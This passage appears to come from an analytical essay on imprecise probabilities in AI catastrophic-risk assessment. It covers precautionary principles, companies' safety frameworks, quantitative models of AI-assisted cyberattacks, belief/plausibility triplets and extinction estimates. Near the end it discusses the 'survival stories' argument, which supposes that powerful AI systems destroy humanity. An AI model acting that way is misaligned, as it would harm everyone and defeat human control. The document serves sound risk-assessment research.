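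Approval voting avoids this if "satisfactory" means above a fixed threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad criticise the common practice of defining it by regret, since a new option can change how much we regret the old ones. But a fixed threshold may fail to distinguish between options when all of them are dangerous. If the risk without a pause is 1% to 25%, neither pausing nor carrying on would ever bring the expected risk below 0.5%. With a threshold of 0.5%, both options would score zero.

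Both rules also depend on how we measure a share of the probability range. Suppose a precaution costs 500 units and prevents a loss of 10,000, so it breaks even when the probability of the loss is 0.05, and that probability again ranges from 0.001 to 0.25. If we give intervals of the same width equal weight, the precaution is the better choice on 80% of the range. If we give each factor of ten equal weight, it is better on only 29%. Starr's rule would therefore have us take the precaution under the first measure and refuse it under the second.

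These shares look very much like second-order probabilities, which would average out to an exact probability of the loss. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that if no function in the set is the one true answer, a share of the set isn't a probability that the truth lies there. They aren't sure this works, and it fits badly with how many researchers in the field describe probabilities as "unknown". Even if the reply succeeds, someone still has to choose the weights, and in the example above, whether to take the precaution depends on that choice.

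### Precautionary principles

A precautionary principle gives priority to avoiding catastrophe, even over large possible benefits. Its supporters often recommend it when nobody can assign definite probabilities or compare the value of all the outcomes. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that some precise versions of the principle lead to contradictions even then. He extends two theorems that the philosopher Martin Peterson published in 2006 to cases where the rankings of both likelihood and value may be incomplete.

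According to the principle in the first theorem, we mustn't choose an option that is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, and if the two are equally likely to do so, either is acceptable. Suppose one policy has a 2% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of causing human extinction, while another has a 1% chance of the first disaster and a 2% chance of the second. Both have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so either is acceptable under the principle. But it seems obvious that we should choose the policy that is less likely to cause extinction. No consistent way of choosing can satisfy both the principle and this judgment.

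The second theorem uses a weaker principle, which applies only when one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad catastrophe and neither chance is negligible. Stewart proves that this principle is inconsistent with accepting even one trade-off of a greater chance of catastrophe for a better chance of something good. This result is less damaging than the first, because assuming that one such trade-off is acceptable comes close to denying the principle. A determined supporter could refuse every such trade-off, but would then have to reject an option that raised the chance of catastrophe from, say, 1% to 2%, however much it benefited everyone who survived.

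We don't need exact probabilities to apply these principles, but we do need to distinguish catastrophes from other bad outcomes and judge which option is more likely to lead to a catastrophe. We can't make that judgment about an AI pause, so neither principle would help us choose, and "be cautious" could mean either pausing or not pausing.

Stewart explores an alternative that combines two familiar rules, using E-admissibility to narrow the options and then Γ-maximin to choose among those that remain. Precaution thus settles what expected value leaves open. The approach requires only the credal set and the values of the outcomes, with no additional weights or confidence levels.

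Both pausing and not pausing pass the first step. The second step favours a pause if the probability functions that assign the highest risk of catastrophe also give a pause a better than even chance of helping. An assessor might be able to make that judgment without an exact figure for either probability.

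## Points, bands and ranges in AI risk assessments

Decision rules for catastrophic risks need a probability or a range of probabilities, and AI companies' safety policies seldom contain either. By 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, their plans for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34%, and the median was 18%.

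None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) as a severity combined with a probability. Some gave only a severity. xAI's limit for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

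These scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Some of the documents have since changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues had assessed.

Weak evidence is a poor reason to leave the probability out of a risk tolerance. It may justify a range for the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, but a tolerance is a limit the company sets for itself. A company might have no idea whether its model's risk is 0.01% or 1% and still decide not to accept more than 0.1%. If it can't decide on a limit, that's because its values don't settle how much risk to accept, not because its evidence is weak.

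Regulators haven't settled what an estimate should look like either. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which commits them to modelling and estimating the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code doesn't define this phrase and that experts don't agree on what it should mean. The phrase alone doesn't require a single number. Koessler and colleagues explain that, under general risk management standards, a likelihood can be a number, a range such as 1–5%, or a word such as "likely".

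### Two ways to model the risk

After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues compared two proposals for putting numbers on AI risk. In the first, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from scenarios. They describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate these figures first without AI and then with it.

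To connect the figures to a particular AI system, they ask experts about benchmark tasks. An expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if the hardest coding task its AI could solve were task X. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty shows how the expert thinks the risk grows with the AI's abilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks with the help of nine cybersecurity experts.

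The second proposal, from Jackson and other colleagues, is a Bayesian network that covers the wider system of attackers and defenders. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, with a probability for each effect under every combination of its causes. This one is meant to show whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. A standard Bayesian network can't represent feedback loops, and it can need many probabilities. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination.

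Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates. The main difference is that the first proposal produces an expected harm for each scenario, while the second produces a probability of crossing a threshold.

Murray and colleagues checked whether a reviewer would notice wrong numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to exactly those three. The test used only one expert, and the result depends on how wrong the false figures were. But it suggests the expert could make finer distinctions than "likely" or "unlikely".

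### An interval can come from a precise model

Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, to each answer about a probability. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value from every curve, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of annual losses, which the researchers can summarise with an interval.

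That interval differs from the range given by a credal set, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that an attacker's chance of success at some step is between 0.04 and 0.43. A Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8 fits this answer well and has a mean of exactly 0.2. Anyone who accepts the distribution should bet on a single attempt as if the probability of success were 0.2. The model also gives an exact probability to every other claim about the attack, such as that losses will exceed $1 million this year.

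The expert's answer didn't determine that average. If we know only that the expert puts 5% of the probability below 0.04, 5% above 0.43 and the rest in between, the average could be anything from about 0.06 to about 0.44. We get the lower figure by putting each of the three portions as low as it can go, and the upper figure by putting each as high as it can go. A credal set would contain every distribution that fits the answer. Murray and colleagues use Beta distributions throughout to keep the model simple and reproducible, so some of the precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

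An analyst can use a probability box without choosing a shape for the distribution. Analysts in many fields draw a loss curve, which shows, for each amount, the probability of losing at least that much. A Monte Carlo simulation produces one such curve. A probability box is a band around the curve that gives a lower and an upper probability for each amount. Its credal set contains every distribution whose curve stays inside the band.

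Suppose an incident can cost nothing, $1 million or $10 million. The band puts the chance of losing at least $1 million between 5% and 20%, and the chance of losing $10 million between 1% and 8%. The expected loss is $1 million times the first chance plus another $9 million times the second, so it lies between $140,000 and $920,000. A simulation would instead give one expected loss, with an interval showing how widely losses vary around it.

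Murray and colleagues considered methods of this kind, including Walley's. They accept that such methods represent ranges of belief cleanly, but chose Bayesian networks because calculating with ranges can take a lot of computation.

### Attack steps that depend on each other

Models like these usually multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. Suppose an attack has three steps and all of them must succeed. Taken separately, the first has a 0.1 to 0.3 chance of success, the second 0.2 to 0.5, and the third 0.05 to 0.2. The chance that all three succeed depends on how they are related:

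| Assumption about the steps | Chance that all three succeed |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.001 to 0.03 |
| Earlier successes never make a later step less likely | 0.001 to 0.2 |
| None | 0 to 0.2 |

If the steps are independent, we multiply the three lower figures to get the lower bound and the three upper figures to get the upper bound. If we assume nothing about how the steps are related, they might never all succeed together, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is then the smallest of the three upper figures, 0.2, as with Anthropic's four claims.

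Assuming independence therefore lowers the upper bound by a factor of almost seven. A safeguard that breaks even at a probability of 0.05 would look like a waste of money at every point in the first range, but could be well worth buying if the steps tend to succeed together. An assessor can restore the positive lower bound without giving another number by judging that success at one step doesn't hinder the next, as the middle row shows.

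Multiplying the chances of each step is safe if experts estimate each one assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Murray and colleagues describe a formula of this kind from Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that misuse causes harm. Wisakanto and colleagues express likelihoods in bands that cover orders of magnitude, and multiplying such bands can produce a very wide range. If each of the three chances is between 0.01 and 0.1, the result is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

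A second kind of dependence remains even then, because the experts may be wrong about several steps for the same reason. Suppose each of three conditional probabilities is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, depending on how capable the AI system turns out to be. If we draw the three values independently, the chance of a successful attack averages 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. If the three values are always all high or all low, it averages 0.063, more than twice as much.

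Jackson and colleagues think this is common. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection, yet most current models treat such estimates as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". Modelling the connections is hard because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs with five estimates to 45 with ten. Murray and colleagues can represent a shared cause in their network. They also mention a more general technique for linking the estimates, but leave it out of their cyberattack example for simplicity.

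The scenarios also cover only part of the risk. Murray and colleagues model a small selection of the 560 possible combinations of their categories of attacker, target and method. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that the results may work as lower bounds on the total risk, which makes them less useful for showing that a system is safe. Even the lower bounds are only as accurate as the estimates for the chosen scenarios, which nobody has been able to check against real catastrophes.

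They propose building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but both rank safeguard A above B and B above C. A company could act on that ranking without deciding which model is right. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy, but catastrophic AI risk has no comparable record, so the weights would again be a matter of judgment.

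### Lohn's half-seen die

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that one probability is the wrong answer to most questions about AI catastrophe, mainly because the uncertainty comes far more from ignorance than from randomness. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also think that incomplete knowledge is the main problem. They expect it to last because behaviour in a laboratory is an uncertain guide to behaviour elsewhere.

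In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3.

These are the belief and plausibility of the theory of evidence, described earlier. For a catastrophe, Lohn writes them as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the support for a catastrophe, N is the support against it, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. The belief is C and the plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

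Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.001 and concerned forecasters put it at 0.25. He shows that the two groups could see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe despite the 250-fold difference in their estimates. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know.

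Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Lohn himself thinks their levels of support probably differed. The concerned group was impressed by cases of a more intelligent species wiping out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

His example also depends on a formula for turning a triplet into a probability, p = C/(C + N). The formula ignores I, which in effect divides the ignorance between the two sides in the same proportion as the evidence. A footnote in the brief compares ignorance to a starting probability of one half, which might suggest splitting it evenly instead. The two methods give very different results:

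| Case | Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief to plausibility | C/(C + N) | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 to 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 to 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned group | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 to 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Some support, none against | [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 0.15 to 1 | 1 | 0.575 |

With an even split, the gap between the two groups shrinks from a factor of 250 to a factor of two, although their triplets haven't changed.

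The last row is the most serious problem for Lohn's formula. An expert with a little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would have to be certain that it will happen. Lohn's own courtroom example conflicts with the formula. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, which gives the triplet [0.8, 0, 0.2] for his guilt. Lohn writes that the probability of guilt is above 80% but that nothing determines how far above, whereas the formula makes it exactly 100%.

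The formula would make sense if C and N measured how strongly the evidence favours each side and we started from even odds, but then they wouldn't be shares of a total that includes ignorance. An even split avoids these problems, but it just gives the midpoint of the range, and the triplet gives no reason to prefer the midpoint. Lohn's method is most useful if we stop once we have the belief and the plausibility.

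### Combining two experts

Combining experts' opinions raises similar problems. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. Their combined belief depends on how we assign the other 85% and 80%, and on the rule for combining the triplets. Dempster's rule removes contradictions by rescaling, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance.

| Reading of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
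|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| All evidence against, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |

In the first row, each expert has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against, so the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32. In the second, the experts agree on a catastrophe with a mass of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a mass of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is contradictory. Excluding it leaves 0.71, and dividing 0.03 by 0.71 gives a combined belief in a catastrophe of 0.042.

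So two experts who nearly agree can produce a combined probability above both of their estimates or far below both. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem also gives 0.042 in the second case, but it does so only if both experts started at 50%, which means each has seen evidence against a catastrophe. If both had started at 10%, their estimates of 15% and 20% would reflect evidence for a catastrophe, and combining that evidence would give about 28%. Someone who reports a combined probability without the starting point omits an assumption that changes the result here by a factor of almost seven.

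These calculations all assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging, which gives a belief of 0.052 for the experts in the last row. He calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming, which fits Walley's complaint that Dempster's rule needs extra assumptions. He also concedes that beliefs may be no more accurate than probabilities.

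He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. In his view, they can learn a lot from the answers without combining them.

### Extinction estimates in public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further than Lohn. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should give no weight to current estimates of extinction risk. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a help to private decision-makers. But a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so, and they argue that nobody can justify these numbers in any of the usual ways.

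One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, but human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, whereas AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments act. That leaves forecasters' judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

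Forecasting records are a poor test of very low probabilities, so they can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They also suspect that published estimates are too high. A forecaster with a wide range has a reason to report the top of it, because a logarithmic score heavily penalises an estimate near zero if the event happens. A published 1% might therefore be the top of a range that starts near zero.

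This is a good argument against treating the tournament's figures as measurements. It also supports the imprecision reply, since Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster has a precise estimate of this risk. Some researchers who use such figures agree that they are rough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses them to work out how much society should pay to avoid extinction, but it describes its inputs as "rough numerical guesses" and makes no predictions.

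The earlier paper *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests a reply by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large set of trials to learn from when they warned against its launch. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. So governments need some view of the risk, though they could use a range instead of a single figure.

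Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of that. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The second condition rules out any precaution, even a cheap one, whose only benefit is to reduce the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They could defend the asymmetry on political grounds, by arguing that those who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof, but the unreliability of the estimates doesn't favor either side.

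### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Even a careful list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and will destroy humanity if they do. Each "survival story" is a way humanity could escape destruction, so the chance of doom is the chance that every story fails. If there are four stories, and each independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom is 1/16, or about 6%.

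*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) praises this method but warns that it could overestimate the risk by leaving out stories, such as ones in which many superhuman AI systems coexist. In the example, a fifth story like the others would halve the chance of doom to about 3%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone who has no reason to favour any outcome, the risk may be higher than it first looks. The four stories are layers of protection that work like the steps of an attack, and if they tend to fail together, the chance that all of them fail could be as high as 50%. Grossi also argues that every estimate of doom is subject to further uncertainty about the options and about whether the list of possible states of the world is complete.

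We can allow for an incomplete list without guessing what is missing. Suppose we keep the 1/16 chance of doom for the listed possibilities but give a 10% probability to something nobody has thought of. If we have no idea whether that would end in doom, the overall chance of doom is between 5.6% (0.9 × 1/16) and 15.6% (the same figure plus 10 percentage points). The 10% is also a judgment, but the range shows how much the result depends on it.

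### Ranges and accountability

An assessor can also use a range to avoid committing to much. If someone puts the chance of an attack between 0 and 0.2, almost no record of attacks could prove them wrong. As the work on scoring showed, the usual ways of rewarding accurate forecasts also fail for ranges.

A range such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" is easier to check than a rating of "low", because critics can compare both ends with evidence and with the company's decisions. It is harder to check than a single estimate of 1 in 10,000. Most of the twelve frameworks use words, so switching to ranges would usually be an improvement.

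Critics can also test some of the estimates behind a range even when they can't test the range itself. Suppose a company says that novices with its model's help have a 0.1 to 0.3 chance of completing one step of an attack. If 25 out of 50 novices complete it in a controlled trial, the company's estimate is almost certainly wrong, because even at a probability of 0.3, 25 or more successes would happen less than 1% of the time. Jackson and colleagues recommend trials like this as a partial check on risk models, though they can't show how often the whole attack would succeed.

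A bigger danger is that a company will choose its decision rule after seeing its range. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Suppose a company's limit is 1% and its range is 0.1% to 3%. It could release the model because the range starts below the limit, or hold it back because the range ends above it. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which favours judging the model by the upper end.

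The rule also affects how a company can gain by distorting its estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on risk can reward artificially low estimates. If the upper end of the range has to be below the limit, a company that wants to release its model has a reason to make the range too narrow. If only the lower end has to be below the limit, the company can pass by widening the range, so it benefits from knowing less about the risk. Outsiders should therefore insist that the upper end be below the limit, and look hardest at the assumptions that keep it down.

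They can do this only if the company publishes those assumptions. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each estimate, with the evidence for them, and having independent evaluators challenge the results. If a company gave a range of 0.001 to 0.03 for the three-step attack and listed independence among its assumptions, a critic who doubted independence could quickly work out that the upper end might be 0.2.
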